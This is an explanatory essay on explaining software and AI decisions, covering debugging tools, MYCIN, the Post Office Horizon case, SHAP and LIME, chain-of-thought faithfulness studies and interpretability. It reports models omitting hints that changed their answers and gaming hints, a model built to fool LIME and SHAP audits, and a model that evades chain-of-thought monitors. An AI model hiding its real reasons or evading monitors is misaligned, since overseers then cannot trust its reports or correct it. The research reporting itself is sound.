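Programmers often don't know where to start a slice. They guess which code is at fault, usually wrongly, and then spend a long time reading unrelated code. *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers) describes a 2009 tool that starts from the output instead. The Whyline records a run of a program. The programmer then clicks on something on the screen and picks a question about it, such as why a line is black. The tool works backwards to the steps that caused the result.

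In an earlier study, people took a median of 10 minutes to find why a 500-line painting program drew the wrong colours, mostly by searching the code for the word "color". With the Whyline, a user can reach the faulty line by asking two questions. That line reads the green slider instead of the blue one.

Ko and Myers tested the Whyline with two real bug reports for a 150,000-line program. The participants were 20 master's students in software engineering, who had 30 minutes for each bug. Ten used the Whyline, and ten used an ordinary debugger, which pauses a program at chosen lines.

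The easier task was to find the code behind a checkbox that the program no longer needed. All ten Whyline users succeeded, compared with three of the others, and the Whyline users took about half as long. The harder task was to find out why a list left out one of two items with the same name. Only four people succeeded, all of them Whyline users. The two groups took about the same time because most people used all the time they were given.

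The groups were small, nobody knew the program beforehand, and neither group could edit the code, which programmers often do while looking for a bug. But the experiment is good evidence that someone can read code and still be unable to explain what it did. The seven people who failed to find the checkbox could read every line of the program. People with the ordinary debugger often read the method that contained the bug and dismissed it as unimportant.

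Even the Whyline users, once they had found the code behind the list, took a long time to understand what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers think this was because the tool had no information about what the program was supposed to do. A better trace wouldn't have helped, because a trace contains only what the program did.

### Rules without reasons

MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, had the same limitation even though its developers designed it to explain itself. It asked a doctor about a patient with a serious infection, then used hundreds of rules from medical experts to suggest which bacteria were responsible and which drugs to give. Its explanations began as a debugging command that displayed the rule in use. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the developers realised that showing the doctor this rule in English would give a "partial justification" for the program's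 question.

A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY to find out the reason for a question. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a consultation in which one of MYCIN's questions is whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times, and MYCIN displays a rule each time. The first rule uses the answer to help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. The second uses that result to help determine whether the patient has received steroids. The third uses steroids as evidence for *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria, to help determine what is causing the meningitis.

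This accurately describes the program's steps, but it doesn't explain why taking steroids is evidence for *E. coli*. The rules didn't include the reason, which is that steroids weaken the immune system, and bacteria that normally live in the body can then cause an infection.

Another rule kept MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The drug builds up in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this either. Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he wrote an essay in 1975 about why such a simple rule was so hard to understand. A doctor who knows that the danger is to the teeth can break the rule for a child who might otherwise die, but the rule alone isn't enough to judge whether that would be safe.

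Clancey found these gaps when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The program also couldn't explain the order of its questions. It tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them, so the order often reflected no diagnostic strategy that a student could learn. When doctors were asked to justify rules they followed, they very often couldn't say why the rules were correct either.

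In the early 1980s, William Swartout tried to solve the problem with a system called XPLAIN. It used medical facts and general principles to write a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug, and recorded how each step of the program followed from those facts and principles. A doctor who wondered why the program required a calcium level could learn that high calcium makes the drug more dangerous.

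### When the people affected can't get the explanation

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system developed by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon was conventional software, but bugs sometimes made it show false losses in a branch's accounts. The Post Office demanded the money from the postmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses that weren't real.

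Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. For practical purposes, the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate for as long as the first version ran, until 2010. The inquiry has left the detailed evidence for these findings to later volumes, which it plans to publish together.

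A postmaster with a shortfall needed to know why the screen showed that number, which is the kind of question the Whyline was built to answer. A general list of Horizon's bugs wouldn't have been enough, because somebody had to trace that branch's transactions through the code. Cipione (2022), in *Expert Witness Report of Charles Cipione*, examined the first version of Horizon for the inquiry and found that mismatches between payments and receipts were a common symptom with varied causes. The team that investigated faults was overwhelmed, partly because the staff who were supposed to filter its calls often didn't.

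The accused depended on other people for the records and information about the bugs, and didn't always get them. The Law Gazette reported evidence that the defence team of one sub-postmaster, Allen, asked for data and never received it. The investigator in the case told the inquiry he had said that cost shouldn't be a consideration. In BBC News' *Post Office 'misled and deceived me' says key lawyer*, a barrister whose firm advised the Post Office says he came to realise that a key expert witness wasn't sharing information about bugs that caused discrepancies.

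English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. This left postmasters to explain Horizon's figures, though they were the people least able to do so. Kroll's warning that a focus on mechanism can hide questions of power applies at least as well here as to neural networks. Engineers could have read Horizon's code, but that didn't help a postmaster who couldn't make them investigate her branch or disclose what they already knew.

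### Dividing a score among the facts

Anyone can check the three-weight refund model's sum, so it doesn't need a separate explanation method. This also makes it useful for showing what such a method does, because readers can compare the method's result with the formula.

The best-known method uses *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised them for explaining models in 2017, under the name SHAP. SHAP divides the difference between one customer's score and the average score among the facts about her request.

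Suppose the shop's average request arrives after 20 days, half the items are sealed, and one request in ten mentions hardship. The average score is then 1.5 − 2 + 1 + 0.09 = 0.59. The customer who was in hospital scored 1.3. For a model that just adds up weighted facts, each contribution is the weight times the difference between her value and the average:

| Fact | Her value | Average | Weight × difference | Contribution |
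|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 31 | 20 | −0.1 × 11 | −1.10 |
| Sealed | 1 | 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 | +1.00 |
| Hardship | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 | +0.81 |

Starting from 0.59, the three contributions bring the score to exactly 1.3.

Most models' outputs are harder to divide among the input facts because the facts interact. In the original refund program, with refusal counted as 0 and approval as 1, an opened item returned on day 40 gets 0 and a sealed one returned on day 10 gets 1. If the date and the seal are changed one at a time to get from the first case to the second, the result stays at 0 until both have changed, so the fact changed last gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each fact 0.5.

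In general, let v(S) be the model's average output when the facts in the set S have this customer's values and the others vary. The Shapley value of fact j is:

φⱼ = average over all orders of [v(facts before j, plus j) − v(facts before j)]

The number of possible sets grows from 8 with three facts to more than a billion with 30, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

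#### Correct numbers that are easy to misread

The table gives the seal and the hardship similar credit, but only the seal was necessary for approval. If the item had been open, the score would have been −0.7 and the model would have refused, but it would have approved her request even without the hospital stay. A customer who wants to know what would have changed the decision needs a counterfactual, which Shapley values don't provide.

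The contributions also depend on what the request is compared with. If the shop's average request arrived after 35 days, this customer's 31 days would count as +0.4 in her favour instead of −1.1 against her, even though her request, the model and the decision would be the same. Both numbers are correct, but a shop could pick the comparison that made its decision look best.

Finally, an explanation of the model may not explain the staff's practice. In the earlier example, where every past customer who mentioned hardship had also phoned, three versions of the model agreed on all the shop's records. For a customer who did both, the explanation would assign +0.81 to the hardship in one version, assign it to the phone call in another, and split it equally between them in the third. Each set of values is correct for its own version, but the manager cannot learn from any of them whether her staff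 cared about the illness or the phone call.

### Explaining a deep network from outside

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, explains a single decision by a model that people can't interpret directly. It makes many altered copies of the request, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and might show that for requests like this one, each extra day lowers the score by about 0.1.

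Someone has to choose how similar a copy must be to the original to count as close, and that choice can change the explanation. The copies are also random, so two runs can produce different explanations of the same decision. Some copies may be unlike any real request, such as a request for a phone that lists a shoe size.

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit those unrealistic copies. They built a model that discriminated by race on real data but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked artificial. This could hide the discrimination from both LIME and SHAP. An honest shop wouldn't do this, but a regulator checking a shop's model with these methods can't assume the shop is honest.

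#### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation can look sensible and have little to do with the model, even when nobody is trying to deceive. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a simple check for this problem in *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change when the weights are randomized.

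Some kinds of map changed a lot, as they should. Others, including those from a method called Guided Backpropagation, stayed much the same. These maps mostly traced the edges in the picture, and they look convincing because objects have edges. The check is only a minimum standard, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues published a more general result in 2024 about methods that, like Shapley values, are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the contributions add up to the difference between this output and the comparison. It is *linear* if, when a model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of theirs. They proved that when a model can be flexible enough, people who use such a method to infer how the output would respond to a small change in a fact may do no better than guessing.

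A network with a single input shows how this can happen. Suppose its score is 0.5 on day 20, the comparison point, and −0.6 on day 31. Completeness then requires the date to contribute −1.1. This contribution depends only on the scores for those two days, so it doesn't show whether another day's delay would hurt a customer, though she would naturally read it that way. The score might rise again on day 32, perhaps because the only people who had returned things that late had good excuses.

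This can't happen with the three-weight model, where every extra day has the same effect. For more flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and testing it directly. To find out what another day would do, the shop can change the date and run the network again. Programmers use the same counterfactual debugging on code, and it doesn't require understanding the network. The answer is reliable only for the change the shop tried.

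#### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Imperfect explanations might still help people anticipate what a model will do. Schuff and colleagues found no such benefit with their word-scoring program, and other results have been mixed. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked people to predict a model's answers on text and tables, with and without explanations produced by several methods. They found clear benefits in only a few cases. LIME helped with tables, and a method based on similar examples helped people predict the model's answer when an input changed. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help.

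Readable models have had mixed results too. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Those who could see a formula with only two facts were best at predicting the model's estimates. But they were no better at judging when to follow the model, and seeing the formula made people worse at noticing its large mistakes about unusual apartments. The researchers suspected information overload. This is a reason for the shop to test whether staff can catch the model's mistakes, not only whether they can follow its arithmetic.

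### The asthma rule

The strongest evidence for readable models comes from a hospital case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, had a rule that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying.

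The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma tended to go straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But using the rule to decide whom to send home could have been fatal. The researchers couldn't tell what else the neural network might have learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

Testing the model on held-out patients wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those with asthma had received the same extra care, and predicting that they would survive was correct. The model predicted how patients would do under the usual treatment, but the hospital wanted to use it to change the treatment.

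Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. They used a *generalised additive model*, which replaces each weight with a curve:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + … + a few terms for pairs of facts

A doctor can look at each curve on a graph, and the developers can correct one curve without retraining the rest of the model. The asthma effect appeared in the new model too, but there it was visible and could be removed. The model was about as accurate as methods that are much harder to interpret.

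Shapley values for a neural network might have revealed the same effect, since asthma would also have lowered that model's predicted risk. So the case doesn't prove that only a readable model could have exposed the rule. But with a readable model, the graph shows doctors the effect the model uses, so they don't have to wonder whether an explanation method got it wrong. With either model, someone with medical knowledge still has to notice that the effect makes no sense.

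### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that a simple explanation that always agreed with a complicated model would make that model unnecessary, while one that didn't always agree would be wrong about some cases. For example, an explanation that matches the model for 90% of customers is wrong for the other 10%, who don't know that they are affected.

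She also denied that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consists of meaningful facts. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well. She argued more generally that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Having many such models caused trouble for D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, but here it lets the developer pick one that people can check.

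Rudin's first argument is strong against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but weaker against those that answer a narrow question. If the shop runs the model to check, and then tells a customer that the model would have approved her request a week earlier, that statement is completely true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine shouldn't insist on explanations when that means less accuracy. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it worked. On this view, a hospital should ask for good evidence that a model improves decisions. The asthma rule shows that accuracy on past patients isn't good enough evidence. Reading the rule was a cheaper and safer way to find the danger than a trial in which the model decided who went home, which might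 have revealed it only by harming someone.

A readable model can also be easier to cheat, since customers who know that hardship helps may claim it falsely. Asking for proof is a better response than keeping the rule secret from honest customers who want to challenge a decision.

#### How much accuracy does readability cost?

*Software 2.0* predicts that people in many fields will have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. On 1,000 refund requests, the first would make 100 mistakes and the second 10, and few shops would accept 90 extra mistakes to get a formula they could read. The figures are illustrative, and the real gap depends heavily on the data.

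The accuracy gap between interpretable models and others is often small for tables of meaningful facts. In a 2025 paper, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 such datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The gap might widen again as networks for tables improve. Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported the same year that TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, clearly outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

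Image models are harder to explain because a single brightness value means nothing by itself. Some networks are built so that people can follow part of their reasoning. ProtoPNet, published by Chaofan Chen and colleagues in 2019, identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photo, such as a wing or a beak, with parts of training photos. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of similar ordinary networks. But people still can't follow how it calculates similarity. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that noise or image compression could change which parts it treated as similar, so even when two matched wings look alike to a person, the network may have matched them for some other reason.

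Similarly, the word-scoring program for restaurant reviews would soon become unreadable if someone added a rule for every phrase like "wasn't good".

The shop's order records are a table of meaningful facts, so the manager has little reason to use a deep network on them unless tests show a large gain. But judging the customers' photos does require a network, and if it gets one wrong, the shop may help the customer most by having a member of staff look at the photo.

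## Does a prompted model's own account explain its output?

If a prompted model refuses a customer a refund, she can ask why, and it will answer in plain English. The practitioner who rated the three kinds of software gave prompts a "high" for explainability for this reason, and many researchers also assume that a model's own account explains its output. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used models' written reasoning and estimates that 244 of them treated that reasoning as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did.

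An account can be plausible, meaning that readers find it convincing, without being faithful. Suppose the model refuses the customer who was in hospital and explains that 31 days is over the limit of 30. This explanation is plausible and cites the right rule. But suppose her message also said that another member of staff had already turned her down, and the model approves the same message without that remark. The explanation is then unfaithful, because it omits the remark that changed the decision.

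People give unfaithful accounts too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, published in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

### Before the answer or after it

A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes before its answer. Because the model chooses each token using all the text so far, the chain of thought can influence the answer:

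p(answer | prompt, request, chain of thought; weights)

If the manager asks for a reason after the decision, the decision is already in the text, and the reason depends on it:

p(reason | prompt, request, decision; weights)

A reason the model writes after its decision can't have influenced that decision. The reason may still be true, but if someone changed "refuse" to "approve" in the text before asking for it, the model would probably write a good defence of approving the request.

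A chain of thought can omit something in the customer's message that affected the decision, because the answer depends directly on the prompt and the request as well as on the reasoning.

### The hint experiment

Nobody has a complete list of a model's real reasons to compare with its account. Researchers get around this by supplying one of the reasons themselves:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
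2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The *disclosure rate* is the share of hint-changed answers for which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. If hints changed 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 50 of those cases, the rate would be 25%.

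Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how they added cues to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* says, roughly, that the result refuted a naive picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

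Those models came before today's *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint:

- the user's own opinion
- an answer the model had supposedly given earlier
- a black square beside one option
- data tags that listed an answer
- leaked grading code
- a message about unauthorised access to the answer

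When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity. When the Anthropic researchers trained a model in a way that made it exploit hints more often, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

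#### Newer reasoning models

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't consistently better. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
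|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

This is a problem for the shop, because customers are much more likely to write that someone important agrees with them than to leak grading code.

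A keyword search also found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. This gap doesn't show why the hint is missing from the answers. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a customer who sees only the reply gets much less information than a manager who can read the chain of thought.

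Anthropic had reported that its newer models used hints too rarely for the test to be informative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the test on 30 models for *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* and found that Anthropic had overstated this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed the black square to a wrong answer on 24% of eligible questions. The open reasoning models were the most likely to acknowledge a hint they had followed. GPT-5 was fairly good at this, but the later GPT-5.6 models rarely did it, although they followed wrong hints more often than many other models.

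The comparison with GPT-5.6 is less certain because OpenAI releases only a summary of its models' reasoning, which may have left out a mention of the cue. Young's disclosure rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the Anthropic figure, perhaps partly because his hints were more explicit. The choice of judge also matters. Redwood's main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rated DeepSeek-R1 much higher than the Anthropic study had, but when Claude 3 Opus judged the same reasoning, the result was close to the Anthropic figure. It is well established that models often leave out a cue that changed their answer, but the exact percentage remains uncertain.

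The manager can run a similar test on her own model by sending the request several times with and without the remark about the other member of staff. If the decisions differ and the reasoning never mentions the remark, she knows that the account is missing something important.

### Does an unmentioned hint show deception?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an account that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's calculation involves a huge number of interacting values, so any description in a few sentences has to leave some of them out.

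In one experiment, researchers took chains of thought that had failed the hint test in three small models and replaced each with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question to see whether any would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. They see this as a sign of incompleteness. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra tries hardly helped with two other kinds of hint. A customer gets only one account, so it doesn't help her that a different one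 might have mentioned the real reason.

Still, an omission doesn't prove deception. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests asking why a chain of thought mentions anything at all. Training mostly rewards correct answers, so the model learns to write down intermediate results that help it reach them. A hint such as "the professor said A" can influence the model without the model writing it down. To show deception, researchers would need evidence that the model had information about the hint's influence and gave a false account because of that information.

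### Tasks that need written reasoning

On this view, written reasoning should be more informative when a model can't solve the task without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its researchers chose maths problems that had whole-number answers and that the models had failed in all ten tries. They then added a clue to each problem. Some clues stated the answer, while for others the model had to do a calculation or solve a puzzle to get it. If a model now gave the right answer, it had almost certainly used the clue.

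In 21,272 runs, the model couldn't have used the clue without written reasoning. It plausibly failed both to show its main steps and to say that it was using a clue in only three of them. This standard is looser than the hint experiment's, since a model that worked through a clue's arithmetic but claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream would pass. Under a stricter standard, where METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, the model wasn't reliably faithful even with complex clues.

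The researchers also had another model, o3, read each chain of thought and judge whether the first model had used a clue. It was right about 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. This accuracy is high, but if only one run in 100 used a clue, about four in five of the runs that o3 flagged would be false positives. The researchers had used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which might have made them mention clues more often than usual.

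*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often an answer depended on each written step, using tasks that included maths problems and judging whether a review was positive. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. For the reasoning model o4-mini, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of the six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. An unnecessary step can still be true, because a model may be able to tell at once that a review is positive and then describe the evidence correctly.

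The shop's requests are mostly easy in this sense. A current model probably doesn't need written steps to see that 31 is more than 30, or to be swayed by a sad story, so its chain of thought is probably less informative about a refund decision than about a long calculation.

### Asking for a reason afterwards

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give the real reason for an answer when asked afterwards. The researchers asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, more than 99% of the lists included the expected item, in this case Einstein.

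The researchers then planted a sentence in the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it. The plausible version said to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The extreme version said to leave him out because he was human and the model hated humans. With both versions, the share of lists with the expected item fell, to between 7% and 44%, which is good evidence that a chain of thought can influence an answer.

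Then they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. This table shows how often it gave the planted reason as its own:

| Model | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Otherwise, the models often invented something respectable, for example that they had wanted to cover a range of scientific fields.

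Some of these rates may be too low because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question after every run, including those in which the model had kept the item and had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of the runs with a plausible reason. If none of those runs counted as disclosures, its disclosure rate in the other runs would be about 63%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%, so the main finding still holds.

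At least one model still had access to the planted text, because it described the text when it confessed. If a service deletes the chain of thought before the customer's next message, the model can't reread it and has to infer a likely reason for its output from the conversation, much as an employee with only the customer's file would.

### Do explanations help predict the next answer?

Even an incomplete explanation could help the manager predict other decisions. If the model's output gives the 30-day limit as the reason for a refusal, she should be able to predict that the model would approve the same request on day 29.

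Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models in this way, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answer to a question that differed in one or two facts. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

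gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain would be 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained useful information. The predictors here were language models, though, and explanations didn't help the people in Schuff and colleagues' experiment. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

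The gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and hit the men. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong.

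Deciding whether to make an exception for someone in hospital is more like resolving a moral dilemma than diagnosing diabetes, so the model's explanation will probably help the manager less with that decision.

Much of the gain also didn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models, and from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models. The models' own explanations were consistently better, which suggests some self-knowledge, but the unrelated models' explanations provided about 90% of the gain. The "high" rating for prompts therefore fits how readable the accounts are, but not how much they reveal.

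### Do models have access to their own internal states?

The small advantage of self-explanations could come from *introspection*, a model's ability to detect and report something about its own internal state that an outsider couldn't work out from its inputs and outputs. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed. In one study it describes, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

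Lindsey (2026) reports more encouraging results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He added the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's calculation while it was running, then checked whether the model reported the concept. Models sometimes noticed the concept and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that such a model may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added a third condition, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its internal state directly. Four open models often reported tampering in this condition too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models, so Lindsey's results might still reflect something more specific.

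Singh and colleagues also point out that accurate reports aren't enough to show introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large would often be right, but nobody would call it introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore requires that a report be accurate, depend on the internal state by an internal route, and come from a representation of that state itself. It concludes that its tests support introspection in this functional sense.

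Detecting an added concept is very different from identifying why the model refused a refund. Singh and colleagues describe a more relevant experiment by Plunkett and others, who fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a choice. The models could report those weights accurately, much as a refund model might give its own formula. But they may have been reporting facts about themselves stored during fine-tuning, rather than observing the decision as they made it.

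### Monitoring the reasoning of newer models

Developers also read chains of thought, often using another model, to catch models misbehaving. A chain of thought can be useful for this without being a complete explanation, as METR's detector showed. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI measures *monitorability* by how much incriminating information a model's chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026).

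In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra also sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from such tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. A model's misbehaviour can therefore become harder to detect even as it becomes less frequent.

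According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), some experts worry more that other companies will copy and extend Astra's design until people can't read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

OpenAI regards training models to behave well as the main protection, with monitoring as an extra layer. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

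## What does looking inside a prompted model explain?

A model's own explanation of a refusal may be wrong, but anyone who has the model's weights can record every number in the calculation that produced the refusal. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to turn these records into explanations. A shop that rents its model would have to leave this work to the supplier.

### Why the weights are not a readable program

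In the refund program, the variable `days` has a name and one job. The nearest thing to a variable in a language model is a *unit*, or neuron, which holds one number calculated from a weighted sum. Most units don't have one job, and the same unit may respond to several unrelated things. A concept that a person would recognise usually involves many units.

One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have units, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose a tiny model has two units but has to represent three concepts (the numbers are invented):

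| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness | 1 | 0 |
| Illness | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Gift | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying the units' values by that concept's row and adding the results. If a message mentions only an illness, the check gives 1 for illness and about −0.5 for the other two concepts, so ignoring negative results leaves only illness. This works as long as few concepts occur together. If all three occurred at once, both units would be zero and the information would be lost.

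No sensible label fits either unit in this model, because unit 1 responds to all three concepts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda write that in real models, a readable *feature* (a pattern of activity that corresponds to something like "illness") typically combines a very large number of units.

### Feature dictionaries

A *sparse feature dictionary* is an attempt to undo this mixing. Researchers train a second model to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a sum of features from a long list:

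activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here dⱼ is the pattern of feature j across the units, and aⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises two things together:

(activity − reconstruction)² + λ · (penalty for active features)

The first part keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second keeps most of the a's at zero, so a person has only a few features to read at a time. A larger λ gives a shorter list but a worse reconstruction. For the tiny model above, a good dictionary would contain the three rows of the table.

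A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activity at one point in the model. A *transcoder* learns to do the same job as a layer of units, which makes it easier to follow the effect of one feature on another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. On average, 235 features were active at each token.

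People label a feature by reading texts in which it is active, and the label can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detected that the model was adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the mistake by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A label like "illness" is harder to check because nobody can list every message about an illness.

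### Tracing one prompt

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features influenced one another, and finally one output token, for a single prompt. Researchers make and test one in four steps:

1. They replace the model's units with features from the dictionary. Wherever the features don't reproduce the original activity, they add a correction called an *error node*. They also fix the model's *attention*, the part that moves information between tokens, as it was for this prompt.
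2. They calculate the influence of each feature on later ones by multiplying its activity by the weight that connects them. If an "illness" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to an "approve" feature has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 0.8.
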